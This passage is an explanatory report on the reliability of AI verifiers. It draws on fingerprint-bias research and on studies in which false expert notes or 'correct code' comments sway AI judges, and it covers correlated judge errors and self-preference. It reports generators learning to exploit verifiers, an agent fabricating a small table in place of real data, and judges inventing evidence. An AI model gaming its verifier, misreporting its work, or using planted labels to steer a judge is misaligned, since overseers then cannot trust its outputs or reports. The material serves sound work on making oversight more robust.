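For a trained generator, *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring the verifier's error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting an accurate measure of success next to the training reward. Checks during training are also worthwhile, because a collapse can happen within a few hundred steps. If the verifier's pass rate keeps rising while the share of correct outputs does not, the generator is probably learning to exploit the verifier. The ground truth for these checks must not be used in the training reward. Developers often save several versions of a model during training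 and keep the one that does best on such a check. Because this is also a form of selection, the final error rate should be measured on tasks that were not used to choose the version.

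## Keeping expectations out of the verifier's judgment

A verifier's prompt often includes more than the work to be checked, such as the generator's summary of what it achieved, the name of the model that did the work, or an earlier reviewer's verdict. Any of these can create an expectation and so lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to search for and weigh evidence so that it fits an expected conclusion. The FBI's mistaken match of a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield shows in unusual detail how this happens, because investigators later learned whose print it was.

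### How the FBI misidentified Brandon Mayfield

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent the FBI a digital image of it. In 2006, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, published its review of what followed.

An FBI examiner marked seven places in the print where a ridge ends or splits, then searched a fingerprint database. The search returned 20 candidates, including Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Large databases tend to produce close non-matches, but Mayfield's print was exceptionally close. As many as ten features in the crime-scene print matched in position with both his finger and that of Ouhnane Daoud, the Algerian who had left it. The Inspector General knew of no earlier case in which prints from different people had agreed on more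 than eight or nine features.

The examiner then began to see similarities that did not exist. His chart for the Spanish police showed 15 points of agreement, but five of them matched nothing on Daoud's finger. All five were blurred or ambiguous in the crime-scene print, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General and its consultants saw little or no reason to mark them without Mayfield's print as a guide. The examiner also changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked for the search, and every change brought his reading closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's print later showed that four of those five original readings had been right.

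The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. The examiner used Mayfield's clear print to interpret the unclear one, then counted that interpretation as evidence that the two matched.

The FBI's examiners were much more forgiving of differences. The whole upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's, and they attributed this to a separate touch, perhaps by another finger, although the ridges lined up across the gap. They had a plausible explanation for every difference, but the identification required all of the explanations to be true. If five independent explanations are each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%.

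A second examiner, who knew what the first had concluded, confirmed the identification. The unit chief also agreed, and later admitted that his high regard for his colleagues had biased his review. On April 13, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, without asking the Spanish police for their reasons, the FBI laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police identified Daoud.

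It is less clear that knowing the earlier verdict caused the second examiner's mistake. Several outside experts on a panel thought this knowledge had tainted the verification, but the Inspector General did not find enough evidence for that. The second examiner had left no notes and declined an interview, and colleagues described him as someone who would not let another examiner's verdict sway him. A court-appointed expert who had no reason to please the FBI made the same mistake.

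The argument from the court's expert is weaker than it looks because he too knew the FBI's conclusion. He later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". He was under no pressure to agree, but he still had the expectation that came from knowing the conclusion.

In about three years as unit chief at the laboratory, the man who reviewed the Mayfield match had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very careful, or the verifiers may have been reluctant to object. Only a test with known errors could distinguish these explanations.

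### Experiments on fingerprint examiners

Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, wanted to know whether fingerprint examiners would reverse their own past decisions if they saw the same prints in a different context. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* reports that Dave Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain they would not.

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2005) reports a test of five fingerprint experts, who had 17 years of experience on average. Each expert received a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experts, working without any context, had confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague told each expert that the pair was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, then asked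 the expert to ignore that and judge only the prints. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the next year but did not know that this was the test. Three now said the prints did not match, one said there was too little information, and one repeated the original verdict.

The study included only five experts, and nobody re-examined the prints without the misleading story, so some of the experts might have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints again reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance of four or more changes among five experts is less than 1 in 2,000, so ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation unless these pairs of prints were much harder than average.

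A better objection is that the story gave the experts more reason to doubt a match than a detective's hunch would, because it presented the pair as a famous, proven mistake. The story also pushed the experts away from a match, so despite the paper's title, the experiment produced missed matches rather than false identifications like Mayfield's.

In *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) used more ordinary context, such as a confession, and included a control set of prints. Six experts made 48 comparisons of prints they had judged before. They changed six decisions, or 12.5%, and only two of the experts were completely consistent. Changes were most common when the comparison was difficult and when the expert had received extra information. But the overall rate is close to the 10% that Kassin and colleagues cite, and six changes are too few to measure how much the context added.

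A 2009 experiment, in which 43 fingerprint specialists made the same six comparisons, more closely resembled the verification step in the Mayfield case. Sixteen specialists received a worksheet and report supposedly from an internationally recognized expert, 12 received conclusions supposedly from a trained examiner, and 15 received no conclusions. Those who saw someone else's conclusions gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones than the control group. Medical students who took the same test tended to make errors when prompted with a wrong conclusion, whereas the specialists became more cautious. That caution probably has a drawback, since an examiner who answers "inconclusive" more often may also confirm fewer true matches.

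Context seems to bias judgments most when prints are unclear. In an earlier experiment by Dror's group, 27 students judged pairs of prints and saw photographs of violent crimes before some of the pairs. They called 47% of ambiguous pairs a match without any context, and 66% when the researchers added the photographs and flashed the words "guilty" and "same" on the screen too briefly for the students to notice. Context made little difference with clear pairs. However, every student went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the rise.

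Not every experiment finds an effect. In one, researchers withheld case information from examiners and students and found no benefit. Context can clearly change an examiner's verdict, but these studies are too small and varied to show how often it causes a false identification.

### How a false note changes an AI judge's verdict

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agentic judges are open to this kind of bias even though they can check the facts for themselves. Four judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, reviewed AI agents' work on five datasets covering databases, file organization, web research, terminal tasks and software bugs. They could read everything the agent had done and use tools to check the result. Separate checks supplied the ground truth.

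In the control arm, Brown and colleagues had each judge review each piece of work three times without a note and took the majority verdict. They then added a one-sentence note contradicting that verdict and had the judge review the work three more times. If the judge had passed the work, they wrote that a domain expert had already reviewed it and was confident that it left some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed it, they wrote that the expert had found every requirement met. They then counted how many verdicts were correct without the note but wrong with it.

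The note overturned some correct verdicts for every judge on every dataset, and up to 40% for one judge on one dataset. It overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts across all five datasets. A few of these verdicts might have changed without the note, because taking the majority of three reviews reduces random changes but doesn't eliminate them. Even a hesitant remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

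Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful changes into three failure modes:

- **Over-trust.** The judge finds the right answer and then defers to the note. One agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it confirmed them again, wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, and failed the work out of deference to the expert.
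- **Hallucination.** The judge invents evidence or a requirement that supports the note. After confirming that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, one judge failed the work on the invented ground that the real files were probably in a different folder.
- **Under-investigation.** The judge stops at the first sign that the note is right. One task called for an analysis of a database of about 300,000 employees, but the agent made up a table of 12 and analyzed that. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real data and rated the work 25% complete. When a note said that the work was complete, the judge made 11 calls, never queried the real data and gave a rating of 95%.

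Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful changes and 75% of Opus 4.7's, while the two open models' failures were spread more evenly. These shares are approximate because a panel of three language models assigned the categories. Opus 4.7 was on that panel and cast the deciding vote when all three disagreed, so it helped classify its own mistakes.

More investigation did not protect the two Claude judges. The note overturned their correct verdicts more often in longer reviews, with correlations of 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.21 for Opus 4.7, while the two open models showed the opposite pattern. The correlations are weak and do not show that extra checking does harm, since a judge may work longer because the case is hard or because its findings contradict the note. But they fit the customer records example, where the judge set aside decisive evidence it already had, so telling it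 to look harder would not have helped.

On four of the five datasets, notes asserting failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than notes asserting success. The judges were more easily led to reject good work than to accept bad work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI judges are simply lenient. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that the agents' own passing tests made claims of success more believable there, or that the judges' training data included these widely used problems.

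The 40% includes good work that the judges wrongly rejected, so it is not a false acceptance rate. A tester can measure the effect on false acceptances by giving the judge the same wrong outputs with and without a note asserting success. Adding a warning such as "an earlier check found problems" is also risky because, like a stricter prompt, it may simply make the judge reject more correct work.

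A further experiment with Sonnet 4.6 tested which features of a note mattered most. The judge read records of failed work and marked which types of error they contained. Telling the judge that the errors were present had far more effect than asking it to check for them. Notes attributed to a domain expert had the most effect, and those attributed to an earlier AI judge had the least. Notes with "definitely" had more effect than notes with "might". A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo note of the same length.

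### Labels inside the work

The work being judged can also contain claims about its own quality. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected one correct and one incorrect program for each of 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages. They removed all comments and had AI judges decide whether each program was correct, then repeated the test with one comment added at the top. The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs.

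| Comment added | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 84.7% | 0.48 |
| Says an expert wrote the code | 39.2% | 84.6% | 0.45 |
| Says "correct code" | 49.0% | 92.2% | 0.43 |
| Says a beginner wrote the code | 29.0% | 79.6% | 0.51 |

Across Python, C++, Java and JavaScript, the expert label raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by only 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points, while the words "correct code" in a comment raised it by 9.4 to 12.3 points. Adding such a comment is much like telling the judge that someone has already checked the program, although the comment names no one and offers no evidence.

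The experts who had a strong effect in Brown and colleagues' experiments gave a verdict on the work, while the comment in Moon and colleagues' test only identified who had written the code. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Both suggest that a claim about whether the work is right matters more than a prestigious name.

The "correct code" label mostly made GPT-4o more lenient, since it accepted more of the correct programs as well as more of the wrong ones. The beginner label made it stricter with both. Prompting the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not remove these effects. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the effects may differ in size for current judges, but a developer can easily repeat the test by adding and removing comments.

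### Judging first and revealing context later

The FBI changed its procedures after the Mayfield case. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), examiners must now document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any known print. If they later rely on a feature they had not marked, they record it on a second photograph and leave the original record unchanged. When another laboratory disagrees with a conclusion, the FBI requires blind verification by an examiner who does not know the earlier result.

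Forensic scientists call the general approach linear sequential unmasking. "Linear" means that the examiner studies the unclear evidence before seeing the clear reference, so the reference cannot shape the first reading. "Sequential unmasking" means that the examiner receives other information in stages, recording a judgment before each one. The examiner may still change a judgment, but the original stays on file with the reason for the change.

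In the Mayfield case, the seven features marked for the database search served as a partial record of this kind. Comparing them with the later chart would have shown that the examiner had changed five. Going back to the crime-scene print is sometimes justified, because a clear print can help an examiner find a faint feature that is really there. With such a record, a reviewer can see which features the examiner noticed only afterwards and judge whether the crime-scene print supports them.

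A developer can adapt the method to an AI verifier by deciding in advance what it needs to know and when. For the customer records, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the verifier receives | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original request, the rules for success, and read-only access to both databases | A verdict, with evidence for each requirement |
| 2 | The agent's own report of what it did | Any claim in the report that the databases contradict, and any change of verdict |
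| 3 | An earlier reviewer's concerns, reworded as questions | The answer to each question, and any change of verdict |
| 4 | The earlier verdict and who gave it, if the verifier needs them at all | Any change of verdict and the evidence for it |

The first stage has to include everything the verifier needs to judge the work. Blinding fails when it removes evidence, as it did for the reward models that scored answers about stories they had not been given. A reasonable rule is to supply anything that helps determine whether the work is correct and withhold others' opinions of it. If an earlier reviewer noticed that the rules had changed, the verifier should receive the new rules in the first stage and the reviewer's verdict in the last.

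Authorship should usually stay hidden from the verifier throughout, because a model's name isn't evidence of whether a particular output is right. Removing the name may not be enough, though, because a judge may still recognize a familiar style. On two datasets where Sonnet 4.6 had also done the work, the note overturned fewer of its verdicts than of Opus 4.7's, and Brown and colleagues think this might be because Sonnet 4.6 prefers its own work.

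The generator's account of its own success is harder to withhold when the output is a report. A separate model can then turn the report into a list of factual claims, such as "all 200 records are in the new table", and leave out general statements of success. The verifier should also work from the original request, because a list drawn only from the report would miss anything the report left out. For code, the developer can remove comments from the copy used in the first stage and restore them later, since the verifier may need to assess them too.

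In the third stage, "The reviewer says that some records are missing" could be reworded as "Check whether any records are missing". This keeps the useful part of the concern, and Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the new wording would sway the judge much less.

The system should store each verdict where the verifier can't alter it. To change a verdict later, the verifier should have to cite evidence that it didn't have before or had misread. In the customer records example, the judge cited only the expert's opinion, so the system could keep the original verdict or send the case to a person. Invented evidence is harder to catch, but if the verifier cites a file or a database query, the system can check the evidence by opening the file or running the query again.

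Brown and colleagues did not test this procedure, and it could introduce a bias of its own. A judge that has committed to a verdict may stick to it despite good evidence. A developer should therefore test the procedure with both true and false notes before relying on it, and count how many verdicts each kind improves or worsens.

### When the context is right

Withholding context can also leave a judge's mistakes uncorrected, because earlier reviewers are sometimes right. Brown and colleagues' notes always contradicted the judge, so whenever the judge had been wrong, the note was correct. Without any safeguard, the notes corrected 30% of Sonnet 4.6's wrong verdicts. Across the cases the researchers classified, about a third of such corrections came from better checking. In most of the others, the verdict ended up right but the judge's work had not really improved.

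The researchers tried four safeguards, and none removed the bias.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Short guide based on the judge's past reviews | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second review of each rejection, without tools | 16% | 29% |

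The one-line warning prevented the most harm but also removed more than half of the helpful corrections. These results may overstate how well the warning and the guide work, because Brown and colleagues wrote both knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

Whether notes help overall depends on how reliable their source is. Suppose a judge is right about 800 of 1,000 outputs, and an earlier reviewer leaves a note on each. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the judge's, the notes will contradict 180 of the judge's 200 wrong verdicts and 80 of its 800 correct ones. If notes that agree with the judge change nothing, then at the rates in the table, the notes will correct 54 wrong verdicts and overturn about 14 correct ones.

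| Accuracy of the earlier reviewer | Wrong verdicts without notes | With notes | With notes and the one-line warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 182 |
| 60% | 200 | 222 | 202 |

The warning does more harm than good when the reviewer is good. It prevents most of the damage from a poor reviewer, but leaving out the notes works slightly better. A developer who doesn't know how accurate the reviewer is can't tell which case applies, and a confident tone doesn't show that the reviewer is accurate.

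Recording the judge's verdict before it sees the note avoids having to choose. The system then has two opinions and can send disagreements to a person. The value of the second opinion depends on how often both are wrong together. With the 90% reviewer, the person would read 260 outputs, including 180 of the judge's 200 mistakes. With the 60% reviewer, the person would read 440 outputs, including only 120 of the mistakes.

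The extra stages also take time and computing power, so it makes sense to reserve them for work where a false acceptance would do serious harm. For database searches, where most candidates are plainly wrong, the Inspector General recommended letting examiners make a quick comparison first and complete the full record only for candidates similar enough to deserve a closer look. A developer mainly worried about false acceptances could likewise run one blind review of every output and save the later stages for those that pass.

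## Using second verifiers that make different mistakes

A second verifier helps only if it catches errors that the first one accepts. Suppose each of three verifiers accepts 10% of wrong outputs. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only 0.1% of wrong outputs (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same outputs fool all three, the figure stays at 10% despite the extra checks.

Most real cases fall in between. If two verifiers each accept a share f of wrong outputs, the share that both accept is:

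f² + r × f × (1 − f)

Here r is the correlation between the two verifiers' verdicts on wrong outputs, which is 0 if the verdicts are independent and 1 if they are always the same. If each verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs (f = 10%) and r is 0.4, both accept 4.6% of wrong outputs, compared with 1% if their verdicts were independent.

### How often a second examiner repeats a mistake

In the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study, each of the six false identifications involved a different pair of prints. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, list what the other examiners concluded about those six pairs. In 143 comparisons, the other examiners answered "exclusion" 116 times and "inconclusive" 27 times, and none repeated a false identification. By the rule of three, another examiner's chance of repeating one is probably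 below about 2%, though that figure is based on only six pairs.

Months later, the researchers gave four of the six pairs back to the examiners who had misjudged them, without telling them they had seen the prints before. Two of the new decisions were exclusions and two were inconclusive. The errors therefore look more like lapses by the examiners than the result of prints that would fool anyone. The 2025 study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, also found that no second examiner repeated a false identification.

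Examiners more often made the same false exclusions. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner would repeat 19% of them, about twice the 8.8% expected if errors were independent. In the 2025 study the figure was 15%, against an overall false exclusion rate of 4.2%. A second examiner would still catch most of these errors, and more than the first examiner would by looking again. Examiners who looked again after seven months repeated 30% of their own false exclusions.

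A second examiner offers less protection when the evidence is misleading. On the harder bullets in the 2023 test, a randomly chosen second participant would have repeated a false match about one time in five.

All these figures come from people who worked without knowing anyone else's answer. In many laboratories, though, the colleague who checks a result already knows the first conclusion. Scurich and Albright describe a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's verdict. If blind examiners disagreed in 5% of cases, informed ones would disagree in about 1%. Nobody knew the true answers in that casework, so we can't tell how many of the extra disagreements caught errors. But an informed colleague's agreement is weaker evidence than a blind one's. One examiner who made a false match in the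 2023 test asked a colleague who knew the conclusion to verify it, and the colleague agreed.

### How often AI judges make the same mistake

AI judges can make the same mistakes even when they don't see each other's verdicts. Iyengar examined eight AI judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. In a third of cases, at least six judges accepted the answer. The judges accepted about half of all wrong answers on average, so if their errors had been independent, at least six would have accepted the same answer in at most 15% of cases.

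Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of judges really contains. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would be worth as much as the nine:

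effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

The denominator is again the design effect, which was 4.13 because the judges' average correlation was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/4.13, or 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli's model of independent judges predicted about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

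Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with definite answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The models are now old, and a panel that reviews code or proofs could behave differently.

Using models from different companies helped only slightly. The errors of two models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check e-commerce labels, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes but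 still did better than any single judge, so a panel can be worthwhile even when its members are far from independent.

A second verifier may repeat the first one's mistakes even if it is a very different kind of model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a model that writes no text and only assigns a probability to each permitted answer. They compared 84 of its most confident errors on rating tasks with the answers of three ordinary language models. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same kind as Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

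Human raters had disagreed with each other on most of Jev's confident errors, so the models may sometimes have shared a defensible opinion. But that does not explain why combining judges improved accuracy so little. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model. These systems mainly saved money. At best, they were 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight.

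### When a majority vote makes acceptance less reliable

A majority vote amplifies the judges' shared tendency to accept or reject an output. If each judge has a 70% chance of accepting an output, a majority of nine will accept it about 90% of the time, but if each has a 30% chance, that falls to about 10%. Voting therefore filters out errors that fool only a few judges but accepts more of the errors that fool most judges.

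It also accepts more of the correct outputs that most judges recognize, so a rise in false acceptances does not settle whether voting does harm. Iyengar proves that, for a given task, a vote among k judges lowers the precision of acceptance exactly when:

false acceptance rate with k judges ÷ false acceptance rate with one > true acceptance rate with k judges ÷ true acceptance rate with one

On MATH-500, going from one judge to nine increased false acceptances by 5.2% and true acceptances by only 2.6%, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance fell from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut false acceptances by 25% and increased true acceptances by 7%, so voting clearly helped.

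The harm on MATH-500 was small. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but its average over all problems hardly changed, and neither did the share of problems for which the system submitted a correct answer. The eight extra verdicts therefore brought little benefit for the money. On GPQA, they raised that share by 4.8 percentage points when the generator made 64 attempts at each question. A developer can find out whether the panel helps on their own task by running it on a few hundred outputs with known answers.

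### Why a chain of checks reaches a ceiling

A stricter system, sometimes called a verifier cascade, accepts an output only if every verifier does. If the verifiers' mistakes were independent, each added check would cut false acceptances by the same factor, and reliability would improve very quickly. Han shows that it improves more slowly when the verifiers share weaknesses, because the first check removes the obvious errors and leaves mainly those that tend to pass checks. The errors that reach the third check are even harder to catch.

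In Han's example, half of the outputs are correct before any checking. Each check accepts every correct output and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. The correlation between two checks' verdicts on a wrong output is 0.3.

| Checks passed | Share correct if errors were independent | Share correct with correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
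| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

In this case reliability keeps improving, but slowly. If some errors pass every check, it eventually stops improving. For example, if 10% of wrong outputs always pass, a correct output is at most 10 times as likely as a wrong one to pass all the checks (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.10), however many the developer adds. If half of the outputs are correct before checking, at most 91% of accepted outputs can be correct. If only a tenth are correct, the limit is 53%. This limit applies to a single output that faces many checks, and the limit on repeated attempts applies in addition to it.

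Too many checks can even lower precision, because real verifiers also reject some correct work. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts 67% of correct outputs on average, but few correct outputs are clear enough to pass nearly every check. Precision peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after 20, because by then the chain has rejected most correct outputs while the most deceptive errors remain.

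Han's data are simulated, so it is unclear how soon real systems reach a ceiling. A developer can estimate the correlation by running a verifier twice on each wrong output. Finding the ceiling is much harder because, with five verdicts per output, errors that pass 97% of the time look almost the same as errors that always pass. In Han's simulation, 50 verdicts per output were enough to tell them apart.

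### When unanimous agreement should reduce confidence

In Kohli's experiment, unanimous verdicts were weaker evidence than they seemed, but they were still right more often than split ones (91% against 63%). Under some conditions, though, further agreement should make people less confident. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) explains this with a police line-up.

A witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if the suspect is innocent. In 1% of line-ups, something is wrong with the procedure, such as a suspect who looks different from everyone else, and each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, their formula gives these results:

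| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

Even if a suspect is guilty, thirteen honest witnesses would rarely all pick that person, because each has only a 52% chance of doing so. A biased line-up can produce unanimity fairly easily, so when all thirteen agree, bias is by far the more likely explanation. Identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt.

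Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if the judges voted unanimously to convict. Their model provides a statistical reason for the rule, though the judges discussed cases together, so their votes were not independent.

Unanimity lowers confidence only if a hidden fault produces agreement more readily than correct work does. Suppose an AI judge accepts 80% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, with independent errors, but in 1% of cases a software fault makes every judge accept every output. If half of the outputs are correct, an output accepted by all three of three judges has a 98% chance of being correct. With nine judges, unanimous approval gives only a 93% chance, because nine judges this strict would all accept a correct output only 13% of the time. If the judges accepted nearly all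 correct outputs, unanimous approval would be normal, and confidence would level off as judges were added instead of falling noticeably.

A developer who sees suspiciously uniform approval can run some obviously wrong outputs through the same system. If every judge accepts those too, the fault is probably in the system rather than in the judges' evaluations.

Even mathematically sound checks have this kind of limit. The Rabin-Miller test, which cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime, wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so repeating it should make errors very rare. But Gunn and colleagues estimate a roughly 1 in 4 trillion chance that a memory error within a month makes the program accept every composite number. After about 21 repetitions, that fault becomes the larger risk, and further repetitions barely reduce the overall chance of error.

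### Judges that resemble the generator

A judge's errors can correlate with the generator's errors as well as with another judge's. In the extreme case, a model checks its own work, and the misunderstanding that caused an error may also prevent the model from noticing it.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. It measured how much the share of correct answers rose when only the answers a verifier accepted were kept. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked those of related models, and largest when they checked those of other model families. The more closely a verifier's own solutions resembled the generator's, the less it helped. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models.

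One reason may be that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but 1–2% of those by the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. If a model misses a mistake during this first check, it will probably miss it in a second.

These results are compatible with Kohli's finding that family matters little, because Kohli compared judges with each other, on sentences that none of them had written. A judge from another family can be a better check on a generator and still make most of the same mistakes as other judges.

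Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs, is a related problem. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured it on requirements that a program can check. In one experiment, judges assessed whether code would pass particular hidden tests, and most wrongly passed their own code more often than code from unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false acceptance rate was 1.8 times as high on its own code, and GPT-5's was 20 times as high. Two of the 12 judges had slightly lower rates on their own code. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the bias was much smaller and statistically clear for only two judges. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias on these instructions but did not eliminate it.

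The factor of 20 probably exaggerates GPT-5's favoritism, because its failures are likely to be subtler than those of the smaller models in the comparison. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer test, which compares how a judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats an equally capable model's wrong answer to the same question. To address a similar problem, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, kept the model under review fixed and compared different judges. Judges from that model's family still favored it by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

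A judge that passes its own subtle errors is a poor check on itself, whether the cause is favoritism or difficulty. The distinction matters less for measuring false acceptances than for explaining them.

Hiding the generator's name does not solve the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides contrary evidence from ten models that judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carried no trace of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection, but labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score. Together, the results suggest that judges respond to both labels and familiar-looking text.

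### Choosing a second check and a rule for combining verdicts

A second verifier's own false acceptance rate can be a misleading guide to its value. A developer should run both verifiers on the same wrong outputs from the live generator and count how many both accept. If, for example, the first judge accepts 100 of 1,000 wrong programs, the developer should count how many of those 100 the second judge also accepts.

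| Second check | Accepts, of all 1,000 | Accepts, of the 100 that fooled the first judge | False acceptance rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI judge | 60 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Software tests | 150 | 15 | 1.5% |

The second judge is better than the tests when used alone but much worse when paired with the first verifier. The third column matters most, and estimating it requires many wrong outputs that the first verifier accepted. If that verifier accepts only 1% of wrong outputs, finding 100 such errors takes about 10,000 wrong outputs.

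The best second verifier is usually one that uses different evidence. Han recommends changing the source of evidence, the type of data or the model family when errors are highly correlated, and *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that a whole family of critics cannot detect some errors. For example, ten judges reading a paper with invented results all see the same plausible numbers, but a program that recalculates the results from the raw data could expose them. Different evidence might also come from running code, opening the sources cited in a factual report, or checking a proof with a formal proof checker.

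Software tests and formal proofs can still share a mistake with the judge if both depend on the same misreading. If a model misunderstands a request and writes the software tests, work based on the same misunderstanding may pass them. Someone else should therefore write the tests from the original request, and a mathematician should confirm that a formal statement means the same as the original claim.

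The rule for combining verdicts should depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose three verifiers each accept 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and 8,000 of 10,000 outputs are correct. In the "shared" columns, 5% of wrong outputs pass every check, 5% of correct ones fail every check, and the remaining mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Correct rejected, independent | Wrong accepted, independent | Correct rejected, shared | Wrong accepted, shared |
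|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Majority of three | 224 | 56 | 461 | 115 |
| All three must accept | 2,168 | 2 | 1,538 | 100 |

With independent errors, requiring all three verifiers to accept, instead of a majority, prevents 54 false acceptances but rejects 1,944 more correct outputs, or 36 for each false acceptance prevented. With shared errors, it prevents only 15 and rejects 1,077 more correct outputs, or about 72 for each. The stricter rule could be worthwhile before an agent deletes a company's records, but probably not for a draft that someone will edit anyway.

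Neither rule suits a panel in which one verifier has much better evidence than the others. If two judges read a program and accept it, and it then crashes on a valid test, a majority vote would still pass the program. A reproducible failure like this should block acceptance regardless of how the judges vote.

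## What can be guaranteed when AI systems oversee stronger ones

Adding a second verifier can lower a false acceptance rate, but the new rate is still an average over outputs like those in the test. Soundness is a stronger limit because it holds whatever the generator does. The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim by answering its questions.

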